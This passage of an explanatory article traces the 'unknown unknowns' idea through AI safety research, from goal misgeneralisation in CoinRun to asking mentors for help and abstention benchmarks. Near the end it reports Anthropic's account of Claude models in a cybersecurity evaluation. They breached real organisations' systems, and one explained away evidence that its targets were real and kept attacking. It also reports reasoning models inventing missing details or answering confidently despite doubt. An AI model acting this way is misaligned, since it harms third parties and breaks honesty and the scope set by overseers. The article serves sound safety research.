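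The evidence for this solution is limited because researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Some of these may have been lucky, and organisations that were not studied may have had the same habits and still had accidents. Perrow's claim is also hard to test, since a long run without a disaster does not prove that one will never happen.

Tempe fits part of his description. The unstable labels, missing goal, braking delay and distracted operator combined within six seconds. Volvo's braking system, a safety device, also created new interactions because its radar could interfere with Uber's. But the accident had many ordinary remedies and was not inevitable. Uber solved the interference problem after the crash by changing its radar's frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or reduced the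 force of the impact. According to the simulations, Volvo's system would probably have done the same.

The blackout fits Perrow's theory better, although it was far less serious. Each car's request for help was reasonable, and the trouble came from many cars making requests at once. Better organisation can make such events rarer and help people recover from them, but it can't guarantee that someone will foresee every combination. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies whose accidents would be catastrophic. Dietterich's rule against deploying AI where an organisation cannot be reliable would sometimes lead to the same decision, but he thought many organisations could meet the standard.

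## How did the framing enter AI safety research?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The idea of unknown unknowns entered the field partly through Dietterich, who won one of its early grants. Other safety researchers came to the same problem through the statistics of distribution shift. They worried more about what an agent does in an unfamiliar situation than about how a classifier labels an unfamiliar object.

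### An open letter and a grant

Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Dietterich and Horvitz both signed it. In an attached document on research priorities, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-authors noted that designers know only part of the environment in which an AI system will operate. Horvitz had started from a similar premise in 2008, but the FLI document made it part of a broader agenda that included security and human control.

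Later that year Dietterich and Horvitz published *Rise of Concerns about AI*, which discussed software bugs, cyberattacks, instructions that a machine takes too literally, and the difficulty of sharing control between people and machines. They wanted AI systems to recognise when to stop and ask people for directions. A system may need to ask what its user wants, as well as hand over hard cases.

FLI also awarded Dietterich $200,000 for a project on anomaly detection, which Kumar (2016) describes in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*. The project is directly linked to his AAAI address, which appears in its list of presentations, and its summary sets out the same progression from known knowns to unknown unknowns. The summary adds that an agent should first make sure its actions avoid unsafe outcomes and only then maximise utility. An agent that takes its own ignorance into account should act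 cautiously and turn to people for help.

The project's early results showed why this would be difficult. Dietterich's team gave items from new classes to classifiers that used conformal prediction. As the training data from the known classes grew, one type of classifier came to assign the new items to those classes with very high confidence.

The grant also supported the team's work on guaranteed detection rates. Kumar describes a plan to extend this work from classifiers to agents such as robots and driverless cars. Before acting, the agent would use a learned model to simulate what might happen next. If the simulation reached a state that the detector rated as alien, the agent would take a safety action and ask for help. Dietterich's general advice was to remove energy from the system, for example by slowing a car, but he acknowledged that braking for unexpected snow could cause a collision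 on an icy road.

### From wrong labels to harmful actions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists "robustness to distributional change" as one of five research problems about accidents. The paper cites FLI's letter and priorities, and co-author Paul Christiano had an FLI grant. It also cites a talk from a December 2015 symposium at which Dietterich spoke. But it cites neither Dietterich nor Horvitz, and its section on distributional change does not use the phrase "unknown unknowns". These links are evidence of a shared research community, but not of direct borrowing of the idea.

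"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its main example. The robot has learned to clean factory floors with harsh materials that could do a lot of damage in an office. The office may also contain pets, which the robot has never encountered and tries to wash with soap. In another example, an agent wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of electricity, sends more and overloads the grid.

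The insect classifier's mistake over a twig stays on a list until someone corrects it, but an agent's mistake can do harm before anyone sees it. The mistake can also change what the agent encounters next. For example, if a robot frightens a dog, the dog's reaction may be even further from the robot's training than the original situation was.

Amodei and colleagues required that a model trained on one distribution, p₀, and used on another, p*, often perform well on p* and detect when it is performing badly. They reviewed several ways to meet these requirements, two of which depend heavily on untested assumptions.

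One remedy is to weight each training example x by p*(x) ÷ p₀(x), so that the training data resemble the new setting. Suppose 90% of a robot's training images show bright rooms and 10% show dim ones, but half the rooms in the office are dim. The bright images get a weight of about 0.56 and the dim ones a weight of 5. This works only if the correct answer for a given input is the same in both settings, which nobody can check without labels from the new one. Reweighting also doesn't help with the pets if no training image contains one.

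Another approach is to estimate a model's error rate in the new setting without labeled data. In a simple case, two models choose between two labels, do better than chance, have the same error rate and make their errors independently. If they agree 82% of the time, each must be wrong about 10% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. But both models may misclassify an unfamiliar object in the same way, which makes the estimated error rate too low.

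Amodei and colleagues also asked what an agent should do once it has detected a problem. It could ask a person, though there may be no time or it may be unclear what to ask. It could also fall back on a cautious plan, gather more information (for instance, by moving closer to someone who is hard to hear), or try a risky step on a small scale first. As far as they knew, hardly anyone had explored this question for agents that learn by trial and reward.

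### Later agendas

FLI's next survey of the field, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), drew heavily on both *Concrete Problems* and FLI's earlier priorities. It placed distributional shift under "uncertainty identification and management", next to methods for learning when a system knows the answer.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) has links to both lines of work. Its first author, Dan Hendrycks, had earlier written a paper with Dietterich on how image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures, and two of his three co-authors had helped to write *Concrete Problems*. It divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving systems the aims their designers intended) and systemic safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this view of safety was wider than that of *Concrete Problems* because it added monitoring and the wider setting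 in which a system operates. Monitoring included both anomaly detection and the search for hidden functions inside a model, which broadened the task to finding surprises in the system as well as in the world.

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation adopted the phrase in its call for proposals on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The agency said that safety requires resilience to "unknown unknowns", and asked for better ways to monitor deployed systems for unexpected hazards and anomalous behaviour.

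More recent work treats distribution shift as several problems. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches specific causes of shift with safety problems so that researchers can adapt methods from one field to the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a shift does not necessarily make a system fail. It adds that the correct response can change even when the inputs stay the same, as when gravity weakens in the game Science Birds.

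### Competent agents with the wrong aim

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent outside its training can stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. This is the most important objection to the framing, because discussions of unknown unknowns usually assume that such an agent will misread the situation or act clumsily.

Research on goal misgeneralisation distinguishes the intended objective, R, which the designers reward in training, from the behavioural objective, R′, which the agent's behaviour appears to serve. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a new setting earns little of the intended reward because it capably pursues R′ instead. It requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not in the new setting. This can happen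 even if the designers specified the reward perfectly, because the training data contain no case in which the two goals require different behaviour.

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, rewarding them only for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

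To find out what the agent was heading for, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time, so its behaviour fitted "move right" better than "go to the wall". But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only made random moves to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and holes better.

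Langosco and colleagues consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. An incompetent system can also kill, as one did in Tempe, but people are more likely to notice that something is wrong with it. An agent pursuing the wrong goal may seem to be working well until someone checks the result.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it. But the designers have to think of moving the coin. If they have not realised that "move right" and "get the coin" are different goals, the difference is an unknown unknown for them too.

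In principle, a novelty alarm could help in CoinRun, since a coin in the middle of a level never appears in training. Novelty is harder to detect in another of the experiments, where an agent earned rewards for opening chests and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it did not need. Since every object was familiar and only the proportions had changed, a detector that judged each object separately would probably have missed the change, though one that counted the objects might have caught it.

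### Asking for help in theory

One reply to the objection is that an agent in an unfamiliar situation should ask for help before acting on any goal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this can be safe and practical. Russell was also first author of FLI's 2015 priorities.

Most algorithms that learn while acting do so by trying different behaviours, which is unacceptable if a single mistake can cause irreparable harm. In the paper's model, the agent receives an input at each step and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

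The researchers measure the agent by its regret, which is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, agent's action)

Here μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, and xₜ is the input. The agent never observes these probabilities and can learn only from the mentor. The aim is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

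This requires a way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that if the mentor's action in one situation is copied in a similar one, it is nearly as safe as the right action there. Copying reduces safety by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.02, copying the earlier action adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

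Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. Suppose that situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the agent can't infer which one from other sections. With L = 1, a wrong action adds a risk of only 0.000025 on average. But an agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and will be wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have been safe throughout. Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case, if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks questions approaches zero, its regret approaches 1, the maximum.

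The main result is that the goal becomes possible when the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the family contains a rule for every possible pattern of actions. For example, the family "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" can produce either action for a single obstacle, but no choice of c brakes for a distant obstacle and not for a nearer one, so its VC dimension is 1. The theorem covers families with a finite VC dimension, as long as the situations are not too concentrated in one small region. It also covers families that meet a stricter condition, even if an adversary chooses each situation.

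The algorithm combines two ways of asking:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate rule. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the rules that would have acted differently.
2. At other times it picks a rule, with a preference for those with high weights, and looks up the action that the rule proposes.
3. It then measures the distance to the nearest past situation in which the mentor took that same action. If the distance is too great, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts.

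The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. The check is a form of novelty detection, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that an existing detector's score could replace it. It is stricter than an ordinary novelty detector in one respect, because the situation must be familiar for the particular action the agent is about to take.

How quickly the guarantee improves depends on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and slow-growing terms, the theorem gives these rates:

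| Measurements (n) | Limit on regret | Increase in steps needed to halve it | Limit on share of steps with a question | Increase in steps needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) | 8 times | T^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| 2 | T^(−1/5) | 32 times | T^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) | 2.1 million times | T^(−1/42) | 4.4 trillion times |

These are worst-case limits, and an agent in an easier environment could do much better. But a robot with a camera has far more than ten measurements, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle and doesn't guarantee how a particular robot will perform in practice.

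Regret also compares the agent with the mentor in the situations that the agent actually meets. If a robot drives onto thin ice, it is compared with a mentor already on the ice, even if the mentor would have stayed on the shore. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible when its actions have permanent effects and it gets only one attempt. They add that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI at all.

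### Asking for help in CoinRun

Plaut later joined an experiment on whether real novelty scores would prompt an agent to ask for help at the right moment. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one CoinRun agent with the coin always at the far right. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, served as the mentor. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the mentor chose its next action whenever it asked for help.

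The researchers first had the agent ask for help when it was uncertain, using five measures of uncertainty that included the maximum probability and the maximum logit. With each measure, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help, and no measure was significantly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had not ended as usual.

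They then tried an anomaly detector, which scored either the raw image or the agent's internal features. It did better, especially with the internal features. However, asking for help at random moments worked about as well as the detector and significantly better than the five uncertainty measures. Random requests come throughout the level, so some bring help before the agent has missed the coin. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the help itself, not from when the detector requested it.

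Asking at better times could have helped much more. Trinh and colleagues trained two programs to decide when to ask, using the test levels, which a designer could not normally do. Both far outperformed every other method. The program that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the agent's internal features, asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

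The researchers conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. In training, the agent could collect the coin just by moving right, so it had no need to recognise it, just as the insect classifier did not need a feature for bark. This evidence is indirect, because the program may have settled on ledges only because that worked well. Langosco and colleagues also found that the coin sometimes affected their agent's estimates of future reward. Even so, the result shows a gap between the theorem and its use. If two situations differ only in the position of the coin, and the features barely register the coin, the distance between the situations will be close to zero and the agent will not ask for help.

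The theoretical algorithm has a partial safeguard because its random questions do not depend on the features. If the mentor turns back for a coin while the agent's rule would continue to the right, a random question can reveal the disagreement. But the agent may make many mistakes before such a question comes, and any of them could be catastrophic.

An agent can also ask about its goal instead of its next action. Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that owns the method, let an agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without rewards. Their program compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, in effect reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at one image for each goal and chose the coin. After further training towards that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. An agent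 that pursued both goals equally, without asking anyone, got it in 65.42%.

One answer about the goal can replace many questions about individual actions. But the agent needed to experience the new levels first, which would be risky if mistakes could not be undone. The right goal also has to be among the candidates, and the person has to be able to recognise it from a picture.

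## Does the framing still fit general-purpose models?

For the insect classifier, an item is novel if it belongs to none of 54 listed groups. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have no such list. They learn from a large part of the text on the web, and often from images too. Outsiders usually can't inspect this training data, so they often can't tell whether an input is novel. Even access to the data wouldn't be enough, because a request can combine familiar parts in a way that no document does.

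Researchers have therefore tested these models on other things that could count as novel: an object missing from the user's list of names, a question the model can't answer, and a situation it misreads while acting.

### Objects missing from the list

A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text and places both in a shared space of features. It can classify an image without any further training:

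1. The user supplies a list of names, such as "stonefly", "caddisfly" and "mayfly".
2. The model converts the image and each name into a series of numbers.
3. It measures how similar the image's numbers are to those of each name, usually by the cosine of the angle between them.
4. It returns the name with the highest similarity.

Suppose a photograph of a twig has similarities of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.20 to the three names. The model returns "stonefly". CLIP, a model of this type, multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, which would give "stonefly" a confidence of 94%. If the user adds "twig" to the list and its similarity is 0.30, the answer changes to "twig", with a confidence above 99%. The model could already recognise twigs, but the user's original list had made the task closed-world again by limiting the answers to three names.

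In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested six classifiers twice each on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In the first round, the classifiers chose from a list of all 1,000 class names. In the second, the researchers removed the correct name for each photograph, so every answer was wrong. A good confidence score would be high for the correct answers in the first round and low for the answers in the second.

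The scores separated the two groups poorly. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46–58% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 38–44% with no threshold. To make 95% of the accepted answers correct, the classifiers had to reject at least 88% of their correct ones. Raw similarity did worse than scores that compare the names with one another, although one might expect it to expose the twig.

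This was a severe test because half of the trials had no correct name available, and the remaining 999 names often included the name of something similar, such as another breed of dog. A classifier that is only occasionally shown unlisted objects would make fewer such errors for each correct answer.

When Miller and colleagues added more and more nouns to the list from WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy, the classifiers became less accurate and worse at rejecting unlisted objects. They then added meaningless strings such as "braxl" and treated any match with one as "unknown". For one classifier, 2,500 of these strings cut the wrong answers in the second round from 50,000 to about 23,000. But they also cut its accuracy in the first round from 76.8% to 68.4%, because some ordinary photographs matched a meaningless string best.

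Many newer models write free-form answers instead of choosing from a list, but they can still fail to reject a request that does not fit the picture. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) describes a test of leading models on 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions. The models rarely abstained, and when they did, the object in the instruction was usually plainly missing. They were less likely to abstain when an instruction could refer to several things. Within the GPT-5.4 family, larger models did little better, and more reasoning made abstention rarer.

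### Questions without an answer

A dog owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose vet prescribed 5 mg per kg. The correct response is to ask what the dog weighs. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, use this example to introduce a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They group the questions by the reason for abstaining (the examples here are invented):

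- Nobody knows the answer, as with the number of inhabited planets.
- The question rests on a falsehood, such as Einstein's second Nobel Prize.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training, as with a sporting record.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The background lacks a necessary detail, such as a price in an arithmetic problem.
- The user's meaning is unclear, as when someone asks when Georgia became independent without saying whether they mean the country or the US state.

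Most of these cases are closer to known unknowns than to unknown unknowns. A model that represents the link between dose and weight can notice that the weight is missing. The changed answer comes closest to an unknown unknown, because the event happened after training and nothing in the question reveals it. Even then, a model can take into account that sporting records change.

The main score, recall, is how often a model abstained on the questions where it should have. Asking for more information or pointing out the problem also counts as abstaining. A smaller language model judged the replies, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. A model could get perfect recall by abstaining every time, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that models seldom abstained when they should have answered.

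Recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on a dataset of medical questions. Size made hardly any difference among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. To measure the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. Given a problem with missing details, one of the reasoning models invented them and then solved it.

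Giving these two models more time to reason improved their accuracy but generally left abstention the same or made it worse. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. If that is right, the models don't always lack the relevant knowledge, and part of the problem is how developers trained them to use it.

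### The reward for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame hallucination on the way developers test their models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so abstaining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

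They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than the target, t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The paper gives the penalty as 2, which does not match its formula. A model 80% likely to be right would gain 0.2 points on average by answering, while one 60% likely to be right would lose 0.6.

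Kalai and colleagues also explain why models make such errors even before anyone grades them. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Reasoning as the Good–Turing estimator does, they argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its data. It would not apply to a program that answered only from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know".

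New scoring rules could reduce guessing, but they would do much less about blind spots. A model that is 99% confident in a false answer will still give it, even if the rules set a 90% confidence threshold for answering. The proposal therefore depends on models' confidence being reasonably accurate. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after initial training but less closely after reinforcement learning.

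A training experiment supports the argument about incentives. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave small models a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate amount, c, for declining. In principle, answering then pays only if the chance of success is above c. In practice, standard training could end with a model that declined every time, because a model that never tries gets almost no signal to start trying again. The researchers instead maximised

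(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the pressure to attempt problems never disappears.

On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The comparison model solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious one solved at most 17.8% and declined at least 73%. This is a large improvement for anyone who has to check the answers. But all these problems had solutions, so the result shows that a model can learn to recognise when a problem is too hard for it, but doesn't show that it can learn to recognise when a question makes no sense.

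### What current models do

None of the models in AbstentionBench is current. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight newer ones on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Their design resembles the one Miller and colleagues used for images. Each question appeared once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place, and "I abstain from answering" was always available. The table shows how often five of the models abstained:

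| Model | Correct answer available | Correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models. The increase was statistically significant for just two, Astra and Fable 5.1. The models differed far more in how often they abstained overall than in how they reacted to the removal.

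The models' limited knowledge of Arctic science explains part of this, since a model that can't identify the correct answer can't detect that it is missing. But Terra's scores imply that it picked the correct answer about half the time when that answer was available, twice the rate expected from chance. When Wilcox and colleagues removed the correct answer, Terra nearly always picked another option. Astra's scores imply that it was right about nine times in ten when it answered and the correct option was available. It achieved this by declining most questions, and it still chose a wrong option about a quarter of the time when there was no right one.

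Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic specialist reviewed them, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong. The study also can't show whether the underlying papers were in any model's training data.

In tests with pictures and documents, too, more abstention can mean fewer correct answers to answerable questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting low stated confidence as abstention. In one comparison, replacing a single model with several agents working in sequence raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 53% to 91% but lowered it on answerable ones from 66% to 46%.

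### Situations that an agent misreads

An agent can recognise everything it encounters and still be wrong about what environment it is in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercises. Across six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed, models gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

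Such exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence that something had gone wrong. The three models involved differed in how they interpreted further signs:

- In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four because of this.
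- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if it was on the real internet. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof of staging. It never went back to the question.
- An internal research model treated the computers it reached as simulated for most of its run. It then noticed that one of them had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real and stopped.

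The current year is an ordinary example of something that training leaves out, since models are still used after their training data end. Mythos 5 treated an unfamiliar date as evidence that the world was fake, but the date was correct.

These cases do not fit the usual description of an unknown unknown. Mythos 5 had considered that the internet might be real, so for the model this was a known unknown, and it reached the wrong conclusion. The open connection was an unknown unknown only for Anthropic and its partner. Unlike players of ARC-AGI-3, who get no instructions, these models started with a false description from a source they had reason to trust. They needed to reject that description, and an alarm that scored each web page or computer separately would probably not have prompted them to.

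This account is Anthropic's own, and the company warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. It is somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped, but that happened in a single run. A model's written reasoning may also omit some of what determined its actions. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope, and it lists live monitoring and checks on connections among the measures that might have prevented the incidents.

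### Broad knowledge and hidden gaps

In his AAAI address, Dietterich complained that AI systems had a model of almost nothing and recommended expanding what they model. General-purpose models have done this on a scale that Cyc's staff never reached by hand. In *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, Dietterich (2024) called them "our first case of creating a broadly-knowledgeable AI system".

He still thought that the field should build something else. He argued that a language model is a statistical model of a knowledge base, not a knowledge base itself. His example is a table of four executives, three of whom work in California and one in Oregon. Karen Lynch, who works in Rhode Island, is not in the table. When someone asks where she works, the database returns "unknown", but a statistical model of the table returns California with a probability of 75% and Oregon with 25%.

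A diagnostic program fails in the same way when its list omits the patient's disease. The example overstates the case against language models, which can name all 50 states and can also reply that they don't know. More generally, Dietterich argues that language models tend to replace an unusual true answer with a more probable one, which he calls "auto-correcting the world". A language model can reply fluently to almost anything, so its user doesn't get even the crude warning that MYCIN gave when it did not recognise a word.

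The Anthropic incidents offer some support for both views, because they show that broad knowledge can help a model notice its mistakes but also defend them. The research model needed broad knowledge to see that a computer was not part of the exercise, which a narrower program could not have done. But Mythos 5 also used broad knowledge to explain away the evidence that it was on the real internet.

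Dietterich proposes instead separating language skill from knowledge of the world. Facts would go into a knowledge graph, a network of linked statements that people can inspect and correct, and other components would handle planning, reasoning, memory and self-monitoring. A language model would translate between the user and the graph. *What's wrong with Large Language Models*, the research centre RBCDSAI's announcement of the talk, includes his claim that this design could address all the shortcomings of language models.

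He is more cautious in his slides. He leaves planning failures and non-linguistic knowledge unaddressed, and acknowledges that people disagree about what is true. He also shows that connecting a language model to a store of facts isn't enough. In a 2023 evaluation of search engines that did this, the retrieved documents did not fully support 48.5% of the generated sentences.

A knowledge graph could restore "unknown" as an honest answer, but only for questions that its categories can express, which is the limit McCarthy found in MYCIN. In his slides, Dietterich proposes that the self-monitoring component check whether answers are socially and ethically acceptable, but he doesn't explain how it would detect that the graph had left something out, although detecting such failures was his first recommendation for unknown unknowns in 2016.
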